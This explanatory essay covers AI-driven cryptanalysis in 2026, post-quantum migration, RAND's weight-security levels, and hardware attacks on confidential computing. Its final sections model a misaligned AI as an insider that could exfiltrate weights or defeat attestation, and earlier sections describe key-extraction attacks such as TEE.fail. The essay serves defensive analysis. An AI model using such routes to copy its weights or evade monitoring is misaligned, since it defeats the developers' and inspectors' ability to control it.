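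Except for the one-time pad, strong encryption is "unbreakable" only in the sense that nobody knows a feasible attack. Even security proofs assume that some mathematical problem is hard, and the evidence for this is that people have tried and failed to solve it. That evidence is stronger for some problems than for others. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, points out in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years. By contrast, SIKE, a fairly new post-quantum method, had passed NIST's early tests when researchers broke it in 2022 with about an hour of computing on an ordinary PC.

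The record also depends on how many people have tried. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, notes that the main archive for cryptography research received about 2,300 papers in 2025. This suggests a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred working on any one kind of post-quantum encryption. AI systems could soon do far more work than that, including tedious searches that people avoid. As with side channels, a computer can score each attempt, and trainers can weaken a cipher until its difficulty suits the current model. Automatic scoring works only for attacks that take little enough computation to run. For a purely theoretical attack, somebody has to check a proof, although proof-checking software can now do much of that.

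### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that we might live in, depending on which problems turn out to be hard.

| World | What is true there | Possible encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Any problem with easily checked solutions is easy to solve | One-time pad only |
| Heuristica | Some of these problems are hard, but hard examples are too difficult to find | One-time pad only |
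| Pessiland | Hard examples are easy to find, but nobody can create one together with its solution | One-time pad only |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Symmetric |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Symmetric and public-key |

Pessiland has hard problems, but they are useless for encryption because Alice needs a puzzle she can solve with her key and an eavesdropper can't solve. In Minicrypt she could encrypt her disk, sign messages and use a key she had agreed on with Bob in person, but she couldn't agree on a key with a stranger over a line that others can tap.

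According to AI Frontiers, researchers broadly agree that we probably live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. Almost any thorough way of scrambling data seems hard to reverse, so it would be surprising if every one-way function failed. Public-key encryption has far fewer candidates because it needs special structure. For example, Diffie-Hellman works only because Alice and Bob get the same secret even though they apply their private numbers in opposite orders. AES neither has nor needs this property.

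An attacker can exploit the mathematical structure of public-key cryptography. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break RSA by finding repeating patterns in the powers of a number. His method also works against Diffie-Hellman and elliptic curves. The best general quantum attack on AES would only halve the effective key length, so a 256-bit key would still give about 128 bits of security. Schneier thought that aliens with much better mathematics might break public-key cryptography but would be unlikely to break all symmetric cryptography, because it is "so much nonlinear muddle".

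None of the 2026 results shows that we live in Minicrypt. That would require proving that no public-key method can work, and breaking individual methods doesn't prove this. The five worlds also describe how difficulty grows with key size, so an attack can make 256-bit keys unsafe without ruling out longer keys of the same kind.

### Published results in 2026

Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found new attacks on two algorithms. One was a simplified version of AES. Cryptanalysts often study simplified ciphers to see how much security margin the full cipher has, and an attack on a simplified version doesn't let anyone decrypt data protected by the full one. The other was a post-quantum method that NIST was still evaluating. Finding a weakness at that stage can keep a poor method from becoming a standard.

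In August, researchers published an attack on McEliece, the oldest post-quantum encryption method, which had survived nearly 50 years of attempts to break it. In McEliece, the sender deliberately adds errors to a coded message, and the private key reveals a hidden structure that makes the errors easy to correct. According to preliminary estimates, the attack reduced the computation needed to find the key to below NIST's security thresholds. NIST bases these on the computation needed to search for an AES key, so a method can fall below its threshold and still be infeasible to break. The researchers acknowledged AI assistance in their proof, but that doesn't establish how much of the attack the AI found.

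Google DeepMind's two findings followed in early November. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), AI agents guided by human experts made them within weeks. One is a way around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk. Experts had long advised replacing keys of this length, so the findings mainly affect systems that nobody has upgraded.

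#### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of the post-quantum standards ML-KEM (formerly Kyber) and ML-DSA, which is for signatures. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. An ML-KEM public key contains a table of numbers A and a list b, where

b = A × s + e

and s is the secret. Without the small random errors e, anyone could find s by ordinary algebra. With them, finding s amounts to finding the grid point closest to a given point, which seems to be very hard.

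ML-KEM uses structured lattices. It builds the matrix A from blocks of 256 rows, where each row is the previous one shifted by one place, with one sign changed. The 256 numbers in the first row therefore determine all 65,536 in the block. This structure makes ML-KEM faster and its keys smaller, but it also gives attackers a pattern they could exploit.

One of Anthropic's papers describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows more slowly than exponentially with the problem size n but faster than any fixed power of n. Such an algorithm may still be useless at realistic sizes. For example, if one attack takes 2^n steps and another takes 2^((log₂ n)³), then at n = 256 the first takes 2^256 steps and the second takes 2^512. The second becomes faster only at around n = 1,000. These formulas are illustrative and don't describe Anthropic's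 algorithm.

The other three papers support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. According to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), software has checked all the proofs in the Lean language. Mistakes in the proofs are therefore unlikely, but the results don't necessarily apply to other lattice systems.

Anthropic gave the results to an outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, before publishing them. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum methods. NIST also assessed the research and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The UK's NCSC said a practical version of the attack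 would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer" (Woollacott, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, 2026). Anthropic agreed that today's systems were not at risk but said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda drew some reassurance from the papers, arguing in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that AI companies are evidently examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this is the best attack they have found. This is reasonable but fairly weak evidence, because it covers only what the companies chose to publish, and their models have been strong enough for such work for less than a year.

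### The warnings of 2 December

Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office issued a joint statement saying that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptography currently in use" but did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, endorsed the guidance. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, said in an interview that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

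At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice papers. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said they did not. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports him as saying that the agencies meant a discovery about other algorithms now in use, and quotes him: "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels.

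The governments have not disclosed which algorithms are affected, who made the discoveries, what an attack would cost, whether it needs a quantum computer, or what else the attacker needs. int08h's blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) explains that an attack requiring many signatures from one device would threaten few people, while one requiring only a public key would threaten nearly everyone who uses the method. If the attacker can do most of the work once and reuse it, as in Logjam, even a very expensive attack could become cheap per target.

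Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, gave three possible explanations in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*: a new attack for ordinary computers, a more efficient attack for quantum computers, or better quantum error correction, which would reduce the size of the computer needed. Postlethwaite said no public information made any of these more plausible than the others.

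### Clues about 256-bit elliptic curves

Valsorda infers from the NSA's guidance that somebody has found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. The NSA tells operators to look for several methods, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. This covers P-256 and Curve25519, the two 256-bit curves that protect most internet connections without post-quantum encryption. The NSA accepts P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA as temporary substitutes.

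The list alone is weak evidence. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) points out that the NSA normally recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so an omitted algorithm isn't necessarily insecure. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi notes that the NSA dropped P-256 from its recommendations a decade ago. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) adds that the guidance doesn't describe any of the listed methods as broken or weakened.

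The choice of substitutes is better evidence, because P-384 is only moderately harder than P-256 for the known quantum attacks and would be an odd substitute if the discovery were a quantum one. Google's response also fits Valsorda's reading. On 3 December, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for websites' identities) that sign with P-256 keys. Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026) reports that about one in four unexpired web certificates depends on such a key. Google is unlikely to impose so much work at just over three months' notice without a strong reason. If the attack is expensive, it also makes sense to replace authorities' keys first, because a single stolen one could let an attacker impersonate any website.

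On the same day, Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, which to cryptographers means weaker than people had believed. The newest report, Cook's *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (2026), from 5 December, relays more specific speculation that a new algorithm reduces the security of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3 bits.

The N/2 comes from the best public attack on a well-chosen curve. The attacker keeps calculating points from the public key until two of them coincide, which yields an equation for the private key. With about 2^N possible points, the first coincidence typically takes about 2^(N/2) steps. The rumour would change the cost as follows:

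| Curve | Best public attack | Rumoured attack |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 2^128 steps | 2^85 steps |
| P-384 | 2^192 steps | 2^128 steps |

An attack on P-256 would take about seven trillion times less work. It would take about 40 times as much work as searching through all 80-bit keys, a search that many experts in 2018 thought large intelligence agencies could do. Cook estimates that the energy would cost between $10 million and $1 billion. If that is right and the attacker has to start again for each key, the attack would be worthwhile against a certificate authority or a foreign ministry, but not against most people.

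It is less clear whether RSA is affected. SMBlog takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. The DeepMind finding suggests some progress, though perhaps not enough to affect 3,072-bit keys. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. His advice could reflect inside knowledge or simple caution.

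### Experts who urged calm

Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the advisories, which he considered a strategic priority and not an emergency. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still wanted businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and said the public should not worry about their bank accounts.

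These statements are compatible with a serious discovery. An attack that costs $100 million per key poses no immediate threat to most people, but attacks tend to improve once someone has shown that they are possible. Prince called the discovery "a big deal" and told people not to underestimate it (ABC News, *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). He and Whitehouse seem to disagree more about tone than about the facts.

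Secrecy makes the warnings harder to assess. On 30 November The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using its AI on mathematics that might break cryptography, including factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems. Withholding an attack gives defenders time, but outside experts can't check it or work out who is at risk. Soghoian worries that a panicked upgrade could cause failures in important systems. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, which nobody outside the agency can answer. Its 2013 budget request for "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities" is too vague to settle the question.

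### Why recorded traffic stays exposed

An attacker who recorded an encrypted connection in 2020 has the ciphertext and the public values that the two sides exchanged to agree on a key. If the attacker later learns how to calculate the key from those values, they can read the whole recording. Switching to a stronger key-agreement method in 2026 protects only new connections, because nobody can re-encrypt the attacker's copy. Forward secrecy doesn't help either, because the attacker calculates the old keys from the recording instead of stealing them from a phone.

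The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Data is at risk if

years it must stay secret + years until the new encryption is in place > years until an attack

If a company will finish its migration in four years and has records that must stay secret for ten, an attack that becomes practical within the next 14 years will expose some of them. SMBlog notes that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, while few people would mind if somebody read their shopping history in 2101.

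Signatures are different because a forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts the key. Replacing the key in time prevents the harm. This is why Valsorda puts encryption first, although he no longer thinks signatures can wait.

Signal's design gives Alice some protection even if the rumour is true. Her phone and Bob's keep exchanging new public values, so an eavesdropper would have to solve many curve problems to follow a long conversation. At $100 million each, that would soon become unaffordable. Signal's parallel post-quantum exchange also protects new messages, but messages recorded before Signal added it depend on the curve alone.

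### Choosing a replacement

Longer keys are the simplest response, since most software already supports P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA. If the rumoured attack is real, a 384-bit curve would restore the 128 bits of security expected from a 256-bit one. But longer keys don't protect against a large quantum computer, and another mathematical advance could make them inadequate too. Valsorda recommends longer keys only where post-quantum methods are not yet available.

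ML-KEM and ML-DSA address the quantum threat, and no published attack comes close to breaking them. Their main weakness is that they rely on structured lattices, which cryptographers have studied for far less time than factoring. Anthropic's papers also give some reason to doubt structured lattices in the long run. Unstructured lattices avoid that particular doubt but require much larger public keys. A public key takes 1,184 bytes in ML-KEM-768 and 15,632 bytes in FrodoKEM-976, a comparable unstructured method.

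A hybrid combines an old method with a new one:

shared key = KDF(elliptic-curve secret, ML-KEM secret)

An attacker has to find both secrets to break a hybrid. If each method had a 5% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the hybrid's chance would be 0.25%. They may not be independent, because an AI that is good enough at mathematics to break one method might also break the other. Even so, a well-designed hybrid should be at least as strong as its stronger part. The most common one combines ML-KEM with Curve25519, which adds only 32 bytes in each direction. The NSA used to discourage hybrids but now permits them, which Valsorda takes as a sign of urgency. For most connections, a hybrid seems the best choice.

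People may have to replace whichever method they choose. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) argues that organisations should plan for this, because cryptography is changing faster than before. In an agile system, an update can swap one algorithm for another without a redesign. Replacing an algorithm everywhere has historically taken 10 to 20 years, according to NIST figures cited by AI Frontiers. If AI breaks methods faster than people can replace them, public-key encryption could become unreliable in practice even if we live in Cryptomania, where secure public-key encryption is mathematically possible.

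Agility is also risky, because a system that supports several algorithms may let an attacker choose the weakest. The original Logjam attack tricked both sides of a connection into using obsolete 512-bit keys. Organisations therefore have to remove old methods as well as add new ones. Removal is harder because old devices stop working.

Official deadlines are still several years away. A US order from June 2026 requires the most important government systems to use post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, with everything else following by 2035. The NCSC has kept its 2030 target for the highest-priority systems, and NIST plans a faster timetable for retiring older methods. Whitehouse says post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic.

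#### Keys shared in advance

The remaining option, symmetric encryption with a key agreed in advance, works even in Minicrypt. Alice and Bob could scan a code from each other's phones when they meet, then use a one-way function to derive a new key after each message, as Signal does.

This doesn't scale to the whole internet. If each pair among n people needs its own key, the total is

n × (n − 1) / 2

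or 499,500 keys for a thousand people. A trusted intermediary reduces this to a thousand, one for each person. When Alice wants to contact Bob, the intermediary sends both of them a fresh key under the keys that it shares with each. SIM cards already hold a secret shared with the phone company in this way. But the intermediary knows every key that it hands out, so it could read the messages, and a government could order it to do so or a hacker could break in.

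AI Frontiers suggests dividing the job among five providers in different countries, at least three of which would have to cooperate to reconstruct a key. No single court order or break-in would be enough to obtain one. The essay proposes building such a system before anyone needs it. It concedes that the privacy would be weaker than with today's end-to-end encryption, which doesn't require users to trust any provider.

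## Threat models for relying on encryption against a capable AI

Even a sound cipher has to run on a machine, which can itself be attacked. This matters for two uses of encryption that AI safety and governance proposals depend on. AI companies encrypt their models' weights to prevent theft, and a regulator or rival government could use confidential computing to check what a data centre is running. A company guarding its own weights can control who touches its servers, but an inspector has no such control over someone else's data centre, and the owner may have a reason to cheat.

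### RAND's attack categories and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing the security system, AI-specific attacks, unusual access to data or networks, physical access, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence, such as bribery. Mathematical attacks on encryption would fit under only two of the 38: vulnerabilities in encryption or authentication, and deliberate backdoors.

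Side channels, including TEMPEST attacks, are classed as "unusual access", along with wiretaps and ways into air-gapped networks. Attackers can install implants through physical access or the supply chain. RAND notes that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The cable costs less than a hundredth as much as the NSA's similar COTTONMOUTH-I.

Experts disagreed more about side channels than about ordinary hacking. RAND listed an attack if there was evidence of real use, if most experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts testified to cases that are not public. Many national-security experts also said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. This somewhat supports the idea that agencies use emanation attacks more than the public record shows, but outsiders can't check the testimony.

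RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures against decryption, leaks and implants |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, as far as practical |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Keys in a key-management system, encryption in transit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Sweeps for unauthorised devices, interfaces that make copying hard |
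| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Protection from the simplest TEMPEST attacks, confidential computing, hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated network, noise and delays against side channels, formal verification of key hardware |

SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. If an attacker had a 30% chance of getting through each layer, its chance of getting through all of them would be 9% at SL3, 0.8% at SL4 and 0.007% at SL5. But this assumes that the layers fail independently. If all eight SL5 layers ran on the same operating system, one flaw in that system could defeat them all.

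#### Large secrets and small ones

Frontier models take up terabytes, which makes them hard to steal through a slow leak. At one bit per second, a 2-terabyte model would take about 500,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes. Encrypting the weights therefore replaces a large secret with one small enough to leak easily through a side channel.

A limit on outgoing data helps even after the key has leaked, because the thief still has to copy the encrypted file. Copying 2 terabytes would take about six months over a connection physically limited to one megabit per second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some considered incredibly useful and others thought ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

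An output limit does little to protect a secret that fits on one page. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to methods for improving AI systems and identifies 44 attack vectors. Some of these methods could leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so an attacker might find it worthwhile to read a researcher's monitor from its radio emissions, even though nobody could steal the weights that way.

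### Progress towards the highest level since 2024

RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that it would probably require help from the national-security community. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to achieve it.

A non-profit task force published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft describes the attacker as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. Its goal is that by 2028 or 2029, AI companies will be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to.

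The draft calls for an air-gapped network, shielded racks for machines that process the weights, and a physical limit on outgoing data. Links between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Even then, Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state. If not, staff may have to carry large transfers between sites on encrypted drives, which could make training one model across several data centres infeasible.

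Today's AI chips also fall short of the draft's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. Commercial chip makers also exclude physical attacks from their threat models. New hardware features take years to develop, so a company that wants SL5 in 2028 has to request them years earlier.

### How confidential computing works

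Confidential computing protects data while a computer is using it, when disk and network encryption no longer help. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a strategic next step for protecting weights, though they considered it not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

Some processors can create a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of memory closed to the rest of the machine. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, the kind of simulated computer that cloud companies rent out. The processor encrypts the region's data before sending it to the memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back. The cloud company's operating system, and the hypervisor that manages its virtual machines, should be able to read only ciphertext there.

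Sealed memory alone doesn't show an outsider what is running inside. For that, the processor provides attestation:

1. It computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the code in the protected region.
2. It signs the hash, together with a fresh random number from the inspector, using an attestation key that comes from a secret in the chip.
3. The inspector checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate for the key.
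4. If the hash matches approved code, the inspector accepts the result or sends the data that the code needs.

An AI company could use attestation to release the decryption key for its weights only to an approved program. A regulator could use it to check that a data centre runs an approved model. But attestation covers only the machines that respond, so it can't rule out an undeclared server in another building. And anyone who extracts the attestation key can sign any hash on any computer, which makes attestation unreliable even for the machines that respond.

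### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In 2025 researchers broke these guarantees by putting a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory. They didn't have to break AES. Current server processors encrypt memory roughly as

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

with no fresh random value. The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so the method fails the standard security game even if AES is perfect. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers changed an input on every write, but protected much less memory. Chip makers gave up this protection on servers as they raised the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

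| Attack | Cost of equipment | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | The motherboard | Read and changed SGX-protected memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | The server's memory slots | SGX attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | The memory slots and a modified operating system | Intel attestation key, and signing keys from AMD-protected machines |

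Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor treats as harmless. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, explains why encryption alone doesn't prevent such attacks. For example, an attacker can save ciphertext and put it back later, and the program will then read out-of-date data without detecting the change. According to KU Leuven, maintenance staff or a government that intercepts equipment could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

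WireTap is a passive attack. Intel (2025) explains that it uses a dictionary matching ciphertexts to their plaintexts, which works when the data has few possible values. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment came from second-hand electronics, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the attack took 45 minutes.

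#### One signature instead of 1.82 million

Both Battering RAM and WireTap worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of listening attack on DDR5, which the newest servers use. They again targeted the secret number k in an ECDSA signature. The signing program cuts k into short chunks and uses each chunk to pick an entry from a table. With a 16-entry table, each choice reveals four bits, so 64 choices reveal all of a 256-bit k. The entries are encrypted, but their ciphertexts repeat, so an attacker who has built a dictionary of them can tell which entry the program picked.

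As in the attack over an internet call, k reveals the signing key, here Intel's attestation key. This attack needed only one signature, compared with 1.82 million for the call attack. Constant-time code didn't help because the leak came from repeated ciphertexts, not timing.

The interposer can monitor only one of the server's memory channels, so Chuang and colleagues modified the operating system to put the relevant data on that channel. With the stolen key, they could make an ordinary program pass as a protected one. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI workloads with no protection while passing the check. This is a serious problem for proposals to verify AI data centres, although the fault was on the Intel side.

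#### The manufacturers' response

Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope. Intel did not plan to issue a vulnerability notice for WireTap or Battering RAM, and it keeps the same position for newer processors in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said it would not fix TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) or a similar attack based on duplicate addresses (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*).

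The manufacturers of secure enclaves had excluded physical attacks in their technical documents, so they didn't break a formal promise. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. The objection is right about how people use the technology, because many customers choose it to avoid trusting whoever operates the machine.

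### What has changed in 2026

The underlying weakness remains. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Newer Xeon processors have an integrity mode that partly protects against duplicate addresses, but it shouldn't stop an attacker who only observes memory traffic. In November 2025 Intel updated its revocation list so that inspectors would reject attestations from the TEE.fail demonstration, but revocation doesn't work against a stolen key that no one has reported.

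In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for hardware fixes unrealistic and proposes checking who manages the machine instead. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. The inspector compares that identifier with the one in the attestation, which adds about five milliseconds. This prevents an attacker from passing off a server at home as one in a guarded data centre.

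This is a good interim defence for someone who trusts the data centre's owner, such as an AI company renting servers from a large cloud provider. It doesn't help an inspector who suspects the owner. Sakurai excludes attackers with access to the organisation's own machines. A treaty inspector would also need physical safeguards, such as tamper-evident seals, cameras or surprise visits, to show that nobody had inserted an interposer.

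### Why unbroken mathematics is not enough

The case against relying on encryption alone has four steps:

1. To be useful, data must be readable somewhere.
2. That place is a physical device running imperfect software.
3. A capable attacker can find and use the device's flaws.
4. The system is therefore no more secure than the device.

For an attacker who can try either route,

chance of success ≥ the larger of (chance of breaking the mathematics, chance of breaking the device)

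Even if the mathematics were unbreakable, the attacker could still go through the device. The recent doubts about some algorithms can only raise the total risk. But the inequality can't be used to estimate how likely the device is to fail, so how much the argument matters depends on the first three steps.

#### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption is a direct challenge to the claim that data must be readable somewhere, because it lets a computer calculate with ciphertext. The simplest form of RSA already allows this for multiplication:

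a^e × b^e = (a × b)^e (mod n)

In RSA with the toy values n = 33 and e = 3, the number 2 encrypts to 8 and the number 4 encrypts to 31. A server multiplies 8 by 31 and gets 17 (mod 33). The key holder decrypts 17 to 8, which is 2 × 4, although the server never had the 2, the 4 or the answer. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, supports both addition and multiplication, which is enough for any calculation.

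In principle, an untrusted data centre could use homomorphic encryption to run an AI model while it stays encrypted. Speed is a major obstacle, since such calculations have typically been thousands of times slower than ordinary ones, or worse. Most practical schemes also rely on structured lattices, and Anthropic has less long-term confidence in these after its recent results. Homomorphic encryption also doesn't by itself prove which calculation the server did, so it can't replace attestation.

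Computing on encrypted data removes the server from the places where the data is readable, but somebody still has to decrypt the answer. If Alice sends encrypted medical data to a server that works this way, the data and the diagnosis are still readable on her phone. Data that people use must therefore be readable on at least one device, though not necessarily on every device that processes it.

#### Formally verified software

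Formal verification could greatly reduce the number of flaws in software. Researchers have begun to apply it to confidential computing, as in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), which covers AMD's protected virtual machines. RAND's SL5 includes the same kind of assurance for key hardware.

Two recent attacks show how a correct proof could still miss a vulnerability. In TEE.fail, the processor encrypted memory as its designers intended, so a proof that it followed the design would have succeeded. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) found that the part of AMD's chip that routes memory requests didn't behave as AMD's documentation described. A proof based on that documentation would have been valid but wouldn't have applied to the real chip.

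Ordinary security reviews also have gaps. Google's review of Intel TDX 1.5 left out attacks that reveal memory access patterns, although the risk was known. Verification still weakens the argument considerably for small, simple devices, but it does less for a phone or an AI server, which has far more code and hardware to model.

#### The need for physical access

Most of the side-channel attacks that researchers have demonstrated require physical access to the device, and an AI on the internet can't, for example, insert an interposer. This is probably the best objection to the claim that a capable attacker can use a device's flaws. Guards, locked racks and searches can stop even a very intelligent attacker who has no way to reach the machine.

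Some attacks on protected memory don't need physical access. Schlüter and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls only the server's start-up firmware and hypervisor, both of which AMD's design treats as untrusted. When the server starts, AMD's security processor writes a table to memory that records who may access each page. The malicious firmware redirects those writes, so the table stays blank and doesn't block the hypervisor. The attacker can then read and change the protected memory, and forge attestations. AMD acknowledged the vulnerability and planned to issue a notice.

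*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software-only attack, which extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. An AI that had broken into a cloud company's management systems could in principle attempt either attack remotely.

An attacker can also get help from people without being nearby. RAND's list includes bribery, extortion and placing a recruit inside the company. The need for physical access therefore makes many attacks slower, riskier and dependent on an accomplice. This requirement protects a well-run data centre much better than a laptop that travels with its owner.

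#### Defenders with AI of their own

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and they often get the best models earlier. At a 2026 summit, Anthropic's Jason Clinton gave a personal estimate that defenders had seven to ten months before an openly available model would have advanced autonomous hacking abilities (Confidential Computing Consortium, *$91,000 in Grants*). He urged them to use that time to strengthen their systems.

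This objection is strong for software that updates quickly but weaker for hardware, such as the processors that TEE.fail affects. It also assumes that the defenders' AI is about as capable as the attacking AI. If the attacking AI is more capable than any AI the defenders can trust, the defenders must use either weaker models or copies of the model they are worried about.

Unbroken encryption doesn't make a secret safe from a capable AI, because the secret's safety also depends on the devices that use it. But such an AI couldn't necessarily read everything. A small, verified device in a guarded room offers far fewer ways in than an ordinary phone or office computer, and may resist attack for a long time.

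### An AI that already runs on the device

The attacks described so far come from outsiders trying to reach the plaintext. An AI that already works on the device may not need such attacks, because encryption only protects data from those without access to the key. An assistant that reads Bob's screen sees his decrypted messages, and a company's AI agent gets readable files because it needs them to do its job.

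A model doesn't automatically control everything on the device it runs on. A chip has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, but the model can't normally read them as a file. To copy them out, it would need access to the storage or memory that holds them and a way to send terabytes of data. Permissions, monitoring and output limits matter more here than the strength of the cipher.

Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat. They say that defences against states largely cover it too, but their draft contains no measures specific to it. The overlap seems real for isolated networks and output limits, which work the same way whether the insider is a person or a model, but staff vetting and guarded entrances do little against a model the company itself has installed.

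Attestation can establish that an approved model is running, but not that it will behave well. The Confidential Computing Consortium reports that Raghu Yeluri of Intel made a similar point at the summit, saying that an agent can run exactly the right code and still be corrupted by the information it receives.

Encryption can still restrict such an AI if the keys are somewhere else. A company can encrypt the files that the AI doesn't need and store their keys on a separate machine that refuses the AI's requests. To read those files, the AI would have to break into that machine, and would face the same obstacles as an outside attacker.
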